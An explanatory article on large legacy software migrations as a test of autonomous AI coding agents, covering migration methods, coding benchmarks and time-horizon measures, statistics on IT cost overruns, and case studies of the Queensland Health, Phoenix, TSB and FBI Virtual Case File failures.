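# Large Legacy Software Migrations as a Test of Autonomous AI Engineering

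## What is a legacy migration, and why use one to test AI?

A legacy system is software that an organisation still uses but whose technology or design makes it costly to maintain or change. A legacy migration moves such a system to another programming language, framework, platform or set of build tools while keeping what it does. Migrations often go wrong, and *A Survey of Research into Legacy System Migration* (Bisbal, Lawless and colleagues, 1997) puts their typical length at five to ten years. AI agents, in which a language model uses tools to work towards a goal, now attempt migrations too, and have ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Researchers have begun to use migrations to measure how much of a long engineering project an AI can do on its own.

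### What makes a system "legacy"

Bisbal and colleagues use a definition from the database researchers Brodie and Stonebraker, who describe a legacy system as one that "significantly resists modification and evolution". Age alone does not make a system legacy, and there is no agreed test for the label. *Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* (2026) describes legacy systems as stable, critical to the business and closely tied to the organisation around them. Owners often retire systems of no value before they can become legacy, so those that remain tend to be risky to replace. According to *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), their usual problems are high maintenance costs, few specialists in the original language, missing or outdated documentation, and a poor fit with modern components.

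The US government runs many legacy systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 69 federal systems and picked out the 11 most in need of replacement (*Information Technology*, 2025). These were 23 to 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses.

Suppose an employer has a payroll program in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. Every month the program reads a file of hours worked, looks up each employee's pay rate and tax code, calculates gross and net pay, prints payslips and sends a list of payments to the bank. The program works, but the two people who understand it are close to retirement, every change in tax law takes weeks to implement, and the mainframe (the large central computer it runs on) is expensive. The employer wants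 the program in Java, which far more programmers know.

### Kinds of migration

Moving the payroll program from COBOL to Java is a language migration. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from three other kinds of migration by which part of the underlying technology changes.

A framework is ready-made code around which programmers organise an application. A framework migration replaces one framework with another, as when the payroll program is already in Java and its payslip website moves to a different web framework. Much of the difficulty comes from code that the employer's programmers never wrote, because the new framework may handle errors or interpret dates typed by users differently from the old one. A platform migration changes the machine or operating system that the program relies on, for instance when payroll moves from the mainframe to ordinary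 servers. A build toolchain migration replaces the tools that turn source code into something a computer can install and run, and can leave the program itself almost unchanged. For example, programmers might replace Maven with Gradle, another build tool for Java.

Real projects mix these. Taking payroll off the mainframe probably means a new language, platform, database and build process all at once.

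### Port or rewrite, all at once or gradually

A port translates the old program piece by piece and keeps its structure, while a rewrite starts from scratch and may change the structure. To port the payroll program, a team might turn each named block of COBOL into one Java method, the nearest equivalent. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at American Express that does this. To rewrite the program, the team would first work out the company's pay rules and then design a new program around them. The port is easier to compare with the original, block by block, but it keeps the awkward old design. A rewrite can fix the design, but it gives the team more chances to change something by accident.

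Ferenczi and colleagues port first and improve the design later, once they trust the new system. They trust it when it reaches parity, meaning that it gives the same outputs as the original system for the same inputs. In 1997, Bisbal and colleagues similarly advised migrating without any enhancement and adding features afterwards. They also saw that organisations ignore this advice because a migration that adds no new functions is hard to justify to whoever pays for it. Organisations therefore add features during the migration, and wherever they do, the two systems' outputs should no longer match.

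How to move the users across is a separate decision. In a "big bang", the team builds the whole replacement and then switches over in one step. For example, June's payroll might run on the mainframe and July's on the new Java system. *The Strangler Fig application pattern* (2023) calls this approach the most straightforward on the surface. Bisbal and colleagues object that the organisation then depends entirely on a system that has never been in operation, and that the organisation's needs may have changed during the years of building. They would accept a big bang for a system that is small, stable and not critical. A team can also port a program and switch in a day, or rewrite one and switch over several years, though people often speak of a "big bang rewrite" as if the two always went together.

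The alternative is gradual replacement, with the old and new systems running side by side. Fowler (2024), in *Strangler Fig*, compares it to a vine that grows around a tree until the tree can die and leave the vine standing. The employer might move one office's staff to the Java program while the COBOL program still pays everyone else. The data must also move gradually. In the sequence Microsoft recommends, engineers first copy the old records into the new database. The new system then writes every change to both databases, while still reading from the old one to check that they agree. The new database takes over only after that.

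To replace a system in parts, the team has to build temporary software, called gateways, to pass requests and data between the old and new parts, then throw it away at the end. Bisbal and colleagues warn that the added complexity can raise the overall risk, and that many old systems are too badly structured to divide up. Fowler accepts that temporary code is extra work but thinks lower risk and earlier benefits outweigh it.

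### The work besides code

A finished Java program would still leave the employer with a good deal to do.

- Data conversion. Decades of pay records have to move, and no single document may describe their format. Bisbal and colleagues note that in old file-based systems the structure of the data sits in the code of individual programs, where engineers must dig it out before they can clean and convert anything.
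- Connected systems. Payroll exchanges files with the bank, the tax authority, the pension fund and the staff database. Code and documentation often leave such links unclear, and a link that the team misses can cause an expensive failure in somebody else's system.
- Cutover, the moment when users and live data switch from the original system to the new one. Somebody has to pick a date that does not fall on payday, decide who can call it off, and prepare a way back. Organisations often run both systems together until they trust the replacement.
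- Training. Payroll clerks need to learn the new screens shortly before they start using them. If the training comes too early they forget it, and if the old screens stay available they may go back to them.

All of this work requires testing, which Bisbal and colleagues estimate can take up to eighty percent of a migration engineer's time. Testing and the other work around the code changes are still necessary when AI helps write them. In *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) used language models to help generate 2,333 proposed changes to the company's packaging and build systems. The bottleneck was getting the teams that owned the software to review, test and deploy the changes, and those teams had accepted 729 when the study ended.

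### Agents, test suites and benchmarks

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as an editor and a shell (a program that runs typed commands). *Autonomous Code Migration for Quantum Programming Languages* (2026) describes the loop as inspecting the code, changing files, running the program and its tests, observing what fails, and revising.

In the payroll program, the agent starts this loop by translating the overtime calculation into Java and running both versions on the same hours. An employee who worked 37.5 hours at $21.37 should get $801.375. The COBOL version pays $801.37 and the Java version $801.38, because COBOL drops the digits that do not fit unless the programmer tells it to round. The agent finds the difference, changes the Java code to drop the extra digit, and runs the comparison again. Giving both systems the same input and comparing the outputs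 is a differential test. If the first Java version had gone live, the extra cent would have been a regression, something that worked in the original system and is broken in the new one.

A test suite is a collection of automatic checks that each run part of a program and compare the result with an expected answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Coding benchmarks usually score an agent with hidden tests, which the agent never sees while it works.

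For some time the best-known coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Each of its 500 tasks gives the agent a real bug report or request from an open-source Python project, together with the project's code. The agent edits the code, and hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else broke. Reviewers judged that 196 of the tasks would take an experienced programmer under fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and evidence that models had seen some of the answers in training.

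With better tests, the tasks would still be short. In a quick repair, the bug report indicates where the problem is and the agent changes a few lines. A long job also requires a plan that still works once the agent gets into the code, and early decisions can cause problems much later. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which GPT-5 solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified but 21% of SWE-EVO, a benchmark whose tasks involve 21 files on average. Newer models do better, but the comparison shows how much worse the same model can do on long tasks than on short ones.

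METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure length directly with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this is not how long an agent can run on its own. Finding long enough tasks has been difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that its original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less and that models had nearly exhausted even an expanded set. A month later, METR (2026) put the set at about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours long. The November update added much longer ones, yet the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A migration that takes a team years is far longer than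 any task in the earlier set.

### The argument for migrations as a test

A long-horizon task is one that would take a skilled person days, weeks or longer. The argument that migrations are a good test of an AI's ability to do such tasks has four premises:

1. People often fail at large migrations.
2. They fail partly because the engineering is hard in ways that are not visible at the start.
3. The original system gives an objective standard of correctness.
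4. An AI that completes such a migration unaided has therefore shown long-horizon ability.

The least disputed of these is that people often fail. By February 2025, agencies had replaced three of the ten federal systems that GAO singled out for replacement in 2019, and large IT projects in general have a record of overruns. *Patterns of Legacy Displacement*, a guide by software consultants, describes a fairly typical organisation that went through a series of three-to-five-year modernisation programmes and had to start over each time. It is less clear what counts as failure, because the same statistic can include projects that are late, abandoned or not properly begun.

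Sources disagree much more about hidden engineering difficulty. Bisbal and colleagues support the premise, arguing that old systems are brittle and that a small change can set off failures that are very hard to trace. GAO, however, attributes the troubles of federal IT projects to weak planning, poorly defined requirements and weak oversight. In the consultants' example, the organisation's needs changed faster than the programme could deliver. Fowler blames both engineering and organisational problems, since the details of existing behaviour are hard to work out and different groups want different things from the replacement. Almost anyone could agree that engineering is partly to blame, so the dispute is over how much. If most migrations fail for organisational reasons, an AI that translates code perfectly has solved a problem that was seldom the cause of failure.

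The original system can supply an expected output for any input, so testers need no separate specification, as Hong and colleagues point out. But a comparison covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and Ferenczi and colleagues report that test data for old systems is often scarce. Some of the old behaviour was also never intended, although people have come to rely on it, and Fowler says much of it is unwanted. If the COBOL program has underpaid one group of workers for years, someone has to decide whether the Java program should do the same. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the people involved with a legacy system differed substantially over which requirements it met. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026), Osmani adds that the code of an old system no longer fully describes how the whole system behaves, because other teams'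 expectations and older services lie outside it. He lists payroll among the areas where he would not let an agent make unsupervised rewrites.

Whether completing a migration demonstrates long-horizon ability is also disputed. METR (2026) pointed out in January that its own test tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. The same doubt applies to a migration that an agent carries out alone in a sealed test environment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. A migration is relatively easy to check when there is a working original to compare it with, so success at one may be little evidence of ability on long projects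 whose quality nobody can judge for months. The term "unaided" also needs qualifying, because although the American Express system ran for hours unattended, its engineers had already decided what to migrate, how to run both versions side by side and what would count as a match.

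## How often do large IT projects overrun, and by how much?

Most IT projects finish close to their budget, but a minority overrun so badly that they pull the average overrun well above the typical one. The evidence covers IT projects in general, including entirely new systems and off-the-shelf packages. Figures on migrations alone are scarce and mostly concern planning rather than cost.

### The typical project and the extreme ones

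Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, compared the budgets of 1,471 IT projects with their final costs. The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six was what they call a "black swan". On average, these projects cost three times as much as planned (a 200% overrun) and overran their schedules by almost 70%. For the overall average to be 27%, the other projects must have finished slightly under budget on average.

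Of the projects in the sample, 92% came from public agencies and 83% were based in the US. Their average cost was $167 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier saw little difference between public and private projects, or between US and European ones, but only about 120 projects came from outside the public sector. The figures are probably best read as a description of American government IT.

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), a related study of 1,355 public-sector projects, found that the typical project had no cost overrun, though projects took 24% longer than expected on average. The same lopsided pattern can appear within a single organisation. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), in a review of earlier research, describes Eveleens and Verhoef's analysis of 867 projects at one organisation, where the average overrun was 286% but the median project came in 38% under budget.

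Surveys produce different figures again, depending on who is asked. According to the same review, ten surveys from 1984 to 2002 found average cost overruns of around a third, with six or seven projects in ten over budget. In another survey, chief financial officers said that only 35% of their own departments' IT projects had come in on budget. Budzier and Flyvbjerg suspect that project managers remember their own projects more favorably than they should.

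This qualifies the premise that people often fail at large migrations. If migrations resemble other IT projects, an AI that finishes one on budget has done roughly what most human teams do.

### A power law, with a worked example

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of how overruns are distributed. It covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies, through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 firms that agreed to share records, out of 367 that the researchers approached. Some of those firms also supplied data on their clients' projects.

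For 4,677 of the projects, the researchers could divide the actual cost by the cost estimated in the final business case. A ratio of 1 means the project cost what was estimated, and 2 means it cost twice as much. The median ratio was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. *Author's clarification* (2023) adds that 1,870 projects cost more than the estimate and 495 cost more than twice as much.

Above a ratio of 2, the ratios followed a power law, in which the chance of exceeding some value falls in proportion to a fixed power of that value. Such a curve has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than under a bell curve. The fitted density is

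f(x) = 0.65 × (x / 2)^−2.3, for x above 2

where x is actual cost divided by estimated cost. The exponent of 2.3 describes how quickly the curve falls, and a lower number would mean a fatter tail. To get the chance of exceeding x, we add up the density from x upwards, which reduces the exponent by one. We then multiply by the share of projects that reached the tail at all:

P(cost more than x times the estimate) = (495 / 4,677) × (x / 2)^−1.3

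Suppose the employer from the payroll example budgets $10 million for its migration and wants to know the chance that it will cost more than $50 million. That is five times the budget, so x is 5. The first factor is 10.6% and the second is about 0.30. If the project is like a random draw from this sample, the chance is therefore about 3.2%, or one in 31.

The chance of a project costing at least five times its estimate under a bell curve depends on which curve the employer uses. The sample's own mean of 1.8 times the estimate and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8.5 would give about 42% of projects a negative cost, which is impossible. A fairer comparison is a bell curve centred on 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, which puts the same 10.6% of projects above double the estimate. A fivefold cost is then five standard deviations above the centre, with a chance of about one in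 3.4 million.

| Final cost exceeds the estimate by a factor of | Power law | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.00003% |
| 10 | 1.3% | effectively zero |

The two curves are close for ordinary overruns but differ by a factor of about 100,000 at five times the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found even more projects above ten times the estimate than their power law predicts. A small set of projects may well contain none of these extreme overruns, which affects how many migrations a test of AI should include.

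Fitting the data better than a bell curve is a weak test, so the researchers also compared the power law with a lognormal distribution, which is lopsided and allows for large overruns. The power law fitted better. They found similar tails for small and large projects, short and long ones, and different types of system. Schedule overruns also followed a power law, with a thinner tail.

The exact percentages warrant caution. It is uncertain where the tail begins, and half of the projects had estimates of $0.7 million or less, far below the cost of a major migration. The data also leave out cancelled projects, and they come from firms that keep good records and share them, which may manage projects better than most. Both limitations probably make human performance look better than it is.

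### Why a few projects might cost so much

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns come from dependencies between the parts of a system. In the payroll program, a change to how the system stores pay rates might force changes to the payslips, the bank file and the pension report, and each of those changes could force others. They compare this to a forest fire, where the damage from one lightning strike depends on how many trees stand close together.

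A simulation tested the idea on a project with 300 components, each expected to cost one unit. About half of the components had no dependencies and most of the others had between one and five, but one had 25 and another had 75. Each run picked a component at random and gave it an extra cost of between 0.1 and 280 units. It then added the same extra cost to every component linked to that component, directly or through other components.

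An extra cost of 140 units in an isolated component raises the project's cost by just under half. If the same problem starts in the component with 75 links, it affects at least 76 components and adds 10,640 units to a project that should have cost 300. After 5,000 runs, the simulated overruns had a power-law tail with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 for real projects.

This makes the explanation plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not test it on real projects. They also built highly connected components into the simulation and assumed that a problem spreads at full strength. The simulated tail begins at about 29 times the budget, compared with 2 times in the real data. If the explanation is right, it supports the view that large projects fail partly because of engineering problems that nobody can see at the start. But the cost data would look the same if the chain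 reaction spread through committees and contracts instead.

### IT compared with other kinds of project

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared IT with 22 other project types and found that IT had the fattest tail of cost overruns. Percival gives the underlying numbers in a newsletter summary of the paper. About 41% of the 5,360 IT projects went over budget, one of the lowest shares of any project type, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games in the data. Only 18% of IT projects overran by more than half, but those projects overran by 453% on average.

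The tail exponent for IT was 0.92. The 2022 study's figure of 2.3 is equivalent to 1.3 here, because the later paper uses the exponent for the chance of exceeding a value. When the exponent is below 1, the fitted curve has no finite average, so the average overrun in a sample tends to keep rising as researchers add projects. No real project can cost an infinite amount, and owners usually abandon projects whose costs keep growing, but the average from past IT projects is still a poor guide to what the next one could cost.

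*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* discusses four existing explanations: IT is a young field, software is intangible, goals are often unclear, and the people affected resist change. The data neither prove nor rule out any of them. The paper adds two more, custom-built designs and rushed decisions. Most of these explanations concern how people choose and run projects rather than how hard the code is to write. All of these studies come from overlapping groups of researchers and may share many projects, so they do not independently confirm one another.

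### Overruns without an engineering failure

An overrun is measured against a forecast, so it depends on the forecast as well as the work. Suppose the payroll migration would cost a competent team $10 million, but the manager in charge expects the board to reject that figure and asks for $6 million. The team does the work well, spends $10 million, and records an overrun of 67%. If the manager had asked for $12 million, the same work would have finished 17% under budget.

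In *Double Whammy*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg attribute part of the pattern in IT costs to political motives of this kind. Honest optimism has the same effect when planners ignore how similar projects turned out. The estimates in the 2022 study also came from negotiations inside organisations and usually included a reserve of no more than 15%. Features that organisations add during a migration can also show up as an overrun if the original budget didn't include them.

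Low estimates explain moderate overruns better than extreme ones. If a project cost five times its budget with no engineering trouble, someone must have approved a fifth of the true cost. That is hard to imagine for a $100 million system, but easier for a very small job. The largest overrun in the 2022 data was on a minor software customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The $1,500 was probably not a serious estimate of the work that followed, yet this one project adds about six percentage points to the sample's average overrun.

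### The Standish success rates

People often cite the CHAOS reports as evidence that software projects usually fail. For the first report, in 1994, the research firm The Standish Group surveyed 365 IT managers and put the success rate at 16.2%. Standish counted a project as successful if it finished on time, on budget and with all its specified features, "challenged" if it was late, over budget or incomplete, and "failed" if it was cancelled. A table by Dominguez for the website Project Smart gives success rates of 34% in 2002 and 32% in 2009, and failure rates of 31% in 1994 and 24% in 2009. Standish later changed its definition of success, so newer rates are not comparable with these.

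The 1994 report also gave an average cost overrun of 189%. *How large are software cost overruns?* (Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold, 2006) compared this figure with those from other surveys, most of which were far smaller. Standish averaged only the projects that had overrun, which may explain part of the gap.

Eveleens and Verhoef made a more basic criticism in 2010, arguing that Standish's categories measure how well a project matched its forecast and count errors in only one direction. A manager who doubles every estimate will rarely go over budget and so will look successful, even though the forecasts are useless. At the organisation where the median project came in 38% under budget, Standish's budget test would count such overestimates as successes. Academics have also complained that the sample leaned towards failures and that Standish was not open about how it collected the data, according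 to Budzier and Flyvbjerg. These problems make the CHAOS rates a poor baseline for comparing human teams with AI.

### Figures on migrations alone

Flyvbjerg and colleagues sort their projects by business purpose, such as human resources or supply chains, so the payroll migration would fall in the same category as a new personnel system. No dataset of similar size appears to cover only migrations, and the closest official evidence comes from the US government's auditors.

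In its 2025 review of the 11 federal legacy systems most in need of replacement, GAO checked whether each agency had a plan with milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system. Three had all of these, six had partial plans, and the two at the Departments of Defense and Energy had none. Modernisation work was reportedly already under way on seven of the eight systems without a complete plan. GAO warns that modernising without one makes cost overruns, delays and failure more likely.

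Four of the 11 systems had also been among the ten on GAO's 2019 list. Agencies had replaced three of those ten. They planned to finish replacing four more within the next few years and two in five years or more, and the last had no completion date. The seven unfinished replacements do not amount to a 70% failure rate, because some may be on schedule and GAO had deliberately picked the systems in the worst condition.

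In a separate review of 16 critical federal IT purchases, most of which replace or modernise legacy systems, GAO judged many to be at high risk of technical problems or budget overruns. GAO assessed these risks before the projects had finished.

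## What went wrong in the best-documented failures?

Faulty code contributed to the best-documented failures, but official investigators put more blame on unclear requirements, poor testing and decisions to launch systems before they were ready. Four cases have detailed public records: the payroll systems of Queensland's health service and Canada's federal government, a British bank's move to a new platform, and an FBI case management system.

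Governments and regulators hold inquiries into disasters, so these cases are not a random sample of migrations. They show how a migration can go wrong but not how often each cause occurs. Investigators may also dwell on management because part of their job is to find out who was responsible. None of the four projects translated its old program into a new language. Queensland and Canada customised commercial software, the bank adapted its parent company's platform, and the FBI ordered a new system that would do things the old one could not.

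### Queensland Health's payroll

Queensland Health, an Australian state's public health service, paid its staff with a system called LATTICE. The supplier planned to stop supporting it in June 2008, and a new pay agreement would add rules the system could not handle. In December 2007 the state hired IBM to replace the systems of many departments, starting with this payroll. IBM was to deliver an interim version with minimal functions by 31 July 2008, at a contract price of A$6.2 million.

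*Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013) traces much of the trouble to the first few weeks. IBM had about two weeks, later extended to four, to establish what the system needed to do. Chesterman writes that sitting with payroll clerks and watching what they did in LATTICE each fortnight would have been a good way to find out. Nobody did this, apparently because it would have taken too long. Queensland Health also failed to tell IBM everything it needed. The two sides later changed the contract about 220 times, often to add requirements they had missed.

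IBM argued that a software developer knows what correct pay is only from the customer's requirements. One of its managers accepted that the system would not apply a rule in an award (a binding agreement on pay and conditions) if Queensland Health had never passed that rule on. Chesterman replied that IBM was the main contractor, had claimed experience with such systems, and should have done more than wait for instructions. Whoever was responsible, software that met every requirement on IBM's list could still have underpaid a nurse.

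The project could have been stopped at several points. In December 2008, a stage of the payroll run that was supposed to finish within eight hours still took more than ten. The contract allowed the state to renegotiate at this point, and Chesterman calls the state's failure to do so a grave error. IBM ran a full system test in early 2009, but after later changes it retested only the parts it expected them to affect. Testing by future users then exposed many defects. The manager of those tests warned that they had covered only 60% of the planned scenarios and that the rest would probably reveal more defects. Managers responded by lowering the pass criteria, reclassifying some defects as less severe and planning manual workarounds.

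They had also decided early on not to run a full parallel payroll test against LATTICE. Comparing the two systems' results on real data could have caught rules missing from the requirements as well as errors in the code.

After ten abandoned attempts, the system went live on 14 March 2010. By then managers feared that LATTICE would collapse and pay nobody. Chesterman found no proper assessment of that risk, and a state team had been keeping LATTICE going at a basic level. The first pay run went reasonably well because it included no corrections to earlier pay periods. The second included such corrections, and the system slowed down and produced errors faster than staff could handle. Many employees got the wrong pay or none at all.

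Some of the faults were ordinary programming mistakes. The software labelled certain payment files by the second in which staff created them, so if two people created files in the same second, it processed only one. It also misreported whether it had published rosters, so payroll officers submitted the same roster repeatedly, which slowed the system further. By July 2013 the state had fixed 456 problems that the official responsible considered unrelated to new or changed requirements.

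Queensland Health had made things harder by moving payroll work from individual hospitals to regional hubs, where officers no longer knew the staff or their rosters. Chesterman accepts that this contributed but thinks a well-built system would have made it manageable.

IBM's price rose to A$25.7 million, more than four times the original figure. Under the power law from the previous section, about 4% of IT projects overrun by that much. The inquiry also cites an estimate of A$1.2 billion over eight years, which appears to include the normal cost of running the payroll, although people often quote it as the cost of the failure. Processing each fortnight's pay took about 1,000 people. The state recovered nothing from IBM, because in 2010 it agreed to drop its claims in return for repairs. According to iTnews' *IBM should never have been appointed, finds Qld payroll inquiry*, the inquiry was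 especially critical of how the state chose IBM.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Queensland's new system lacked some functions because nobody had written them down. Canada's government deliberately removed many functions from its new payroll system to save money.

The old system was 40 years old and paid 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies. In 2009 the government approved C$310 million to replace it, including C$155 million for the new software, called Phoenix. IBM won the contract to build Phoenix using PeopleSoft, a commercial product. The government expected to save C$70 million a year, largely by replacing 1,200 pay advisers (staff who process pay and correct errors) with 550 employees at a new pay centre in Miramichi.

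The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that after IBM put the price of the software at C$274 million in 2012, the executives in charge cut the work to fit the budget instead of asking for more money. They removed or postponed more than 100 functions and shortened the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two. One of the postponed functions was retroactive pay, which employees receive, for example, after temporarily doing a more senior job.

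The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions that the department had planned for the launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed a test, and the department never retested them. It also never tested Phoenix as a whole. A trial with a single department might have exposed the problems while the old system was still paying everyone, but in June 2015 the executives cancelled it because Phoenix had major defects. They had no time to reschedule the trial without delaying the launch, so they launched without it.

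Data conversion also caused problems. In January 2016 departments reported that errors in the records copied from the old system had put hundreds of employees at risk of receiving the wrong pay or none. In a report delivered on 11 February, Gartner, a consulting company, recommended starting with departments whose pay was simple and running the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider this advice before the first 34 departments switched to Phoenix on 24 February. The other 67 followed in April.

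By June 2017 the government had more than C$520 million of pay errors outstanding, counting both overpayments and underpayments. About 30% of employees had a pay error in early April 2016, and 51% did a year later. The Auditor General concluded that Phoenix had so far been less efficient and more costly than the system it replaced.

Even flawless software would have left the pay centre with too much work. Before the centralisation, each adviser handled an average of 184 employees' files. Many experienced advisers did not move to Miramichi, and in 2015 the advisers there handled about 150 files each. The plan assumed that each would handle 400 once Phoenix was running, so the software would have had to make them almost three times as productive.

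The Auditor General called the Phoenix project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". The senior official responsible for the department heard about progress only from the executives running the project. Those executives also had authority over the outside reviewers who declared Phoenix ready, and they approved the list of people the reviewers could interview.

### TSB Bank's new platform

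TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB the following year and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new platform.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), from one of the UK's two main bank regulators, criticises how TSB set the schedule. TSB chose a cutover date of 5 November 2017 and worked backwards, and it later admitted that it had based the date "on very little information". In September 2017 it abandoned that date and announced that it would migrate in early 2018 instead, almost a month before its board approved a revised plan. It moved most of its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. This was close to a big-bang migration. TSB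 had switched some functions earlier, but it had no practical way back to the Lloyds platform once it had moved the data.

The data arrived safely, but the services that used it did not work properly, and the failures affected all 550 TSB branches as well as telephone, online and mobile banking. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown*, reports that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for weeks, and that the episode cost TSB £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses. Some problems lasted until December, according to *UK financial regulators levy nearly 50 million in fines* (2022) by the law firm Morgan Lewis, which also describes how fraudsters exploited the confusion.

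The direct technical causes included coding errors, wrong settings and a lack of capacity. TSB had two data centres that were meant to share the work, so that customers would keep their service if one failed. It had planned to test both together, but a few weeks before the cutover it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. Nobody documented this decision, identified it as a risk or raised it with senior managers. After the launch, errors in how the two centres worked together cut off customers using the app and the website. The Prudential Regulation Authority says the original test might have found some of those errors.

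TSB commissioned its own investigation from the law firm Slaughter and May. Tech Monitor quotes the firm's finding that TSB and SABIS ran performance tests on equipment that was already providing some live services, which limited what they could test. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the platform was "neither stable nor complete" and that SABIS was not ready to run it. TSB's chairman accepted that things had gone wrong but said the report did not give the full picture.

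The board received assurances before it approved the cutover. The main memo on readiness ran to 972 pages. SABIS also confirmed in writing that it was ready, but parts of its letter and its subcontractors' confirmations described work they expected to finish. TSB did not check how carefully SABIS had examined its subcontractors' statements. The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in total, and the Bank of England later announced a fine for TSB's former chief information officer over the assurance he had given the board about SABIS.

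Computer Weekly quotes a contrasting example from IBM. When IBM helped another financial institution change platforms, it ran several trial migrations and reversed each one before the launch. The new platform then opened to the project team, staff, and selected groups of customers before everyone else. This is a vendor's account of its own work and does not name the institution, but it shows that a bank can launch a new platform in stages.

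### The FBI's Virtual Case File

The FBI never switched to its Virtual Case File, which was supposed to replace Automated Case Support, an obsolete system that agents used alongside paper files. In June 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC for this part of a larger modernisation programme. It budgeted $119.2 million and expected to finish in June 2004.

Under the first plan, SAIC would give the old system a web interface. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI decided that this would not meet its needs. It asked for a completely new system in which electronic files would replace paper, and it wanted the first version by December 2003. In *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005), the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General lists poorly defined and changing requirements first among the causes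 of delay. It also lists weak contracts, unrealistic schedules and a lack of continuity in management. The computers and network that the system needed were finished 22 months behind an accelerated schedule.

SAIC delivered a first version on time, but the FBI rejected it and listed 17 problems. These faults do not seem to have been the main obstacle. FBI staff told the Inspector General that all 17 had been corrected by 7 March 2004, about three months later, yet the system still needed important work on security and records management. In January 2005 an FBI official said that SAIC had completed only a tenth of the planned capability, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005). The Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Pre-Acquisition Planning* (2006) records that the FBI cancelled the project two months later. The FBI had committed $170 million to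 it.

On paper that is an overrun of 43%, far smaller than Queensland's, but the FBI had no working system to show for it.

### Netscape and the New York Times

The best-known argument against rewriting software is a 2000 essay by Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked on Microsoft Excel. *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* criticised Netscape for rewriting its web browser from scratch. The company went almost three years without a major release while Microsoft took its users. Spolsky argued that programmers underrate old code because reading code is harder than writing it. He said the ugly parts are often fixes for problems found only through use, which a team that starts over has to discover again.

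One defense of Netscape's rewrite is that the new code later became the basis of Firefox, a successful browser, though too late to help Netscape. The rewrite's effect is also hard to separate from that of Microsoft's decision to include its own browser with Windows.

Spolsky's argument fits the two payroll failures fairly well, because LATTICE and the old Canadian system both handled awkward cases that their replacements missed or left out. The argument explains much less about TSB, where the trouble was mostly in running the new platform, or about the FBI, which wanted functions its old code had never had.

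The New York Times allows a more direct comparison, because it tried two methods on one system. It managed home-delivery subscriptions with an old COBOL program, and an attempt to rewrite the program by hand failed. The newspaper later used a tool to translate the COBOL into Java automatically, and the Java version went live in 2017. This account comes from the company that sold the translation and from Amazon Web Services, which hosts the result. The case is some evidence that a port can succeed where a rewrite has failed. However, the second team could learn from the first team's mistakes, and the published cases are a biased sample, because vendors publicise their successes and governments investigate their disasters.

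### Would perfect code have prevented the failures?

The table rates how much each cause contributed to the four failures. The ratings are a judgement based on the official findings, since the investigators did not use a common set of categories. The table omits Netscape and the New York Times because neither had a comparable inquiry.

| Cause | Queensland Health | Phoenix | TSB | Virtual Case File |
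|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown requirements | Major | Partial | None reported | Major |
| Faulty code | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Data conversion | Partial | Partial | None reported | None reported |
| Inadequate testing | Major | Major | Major | None reported |
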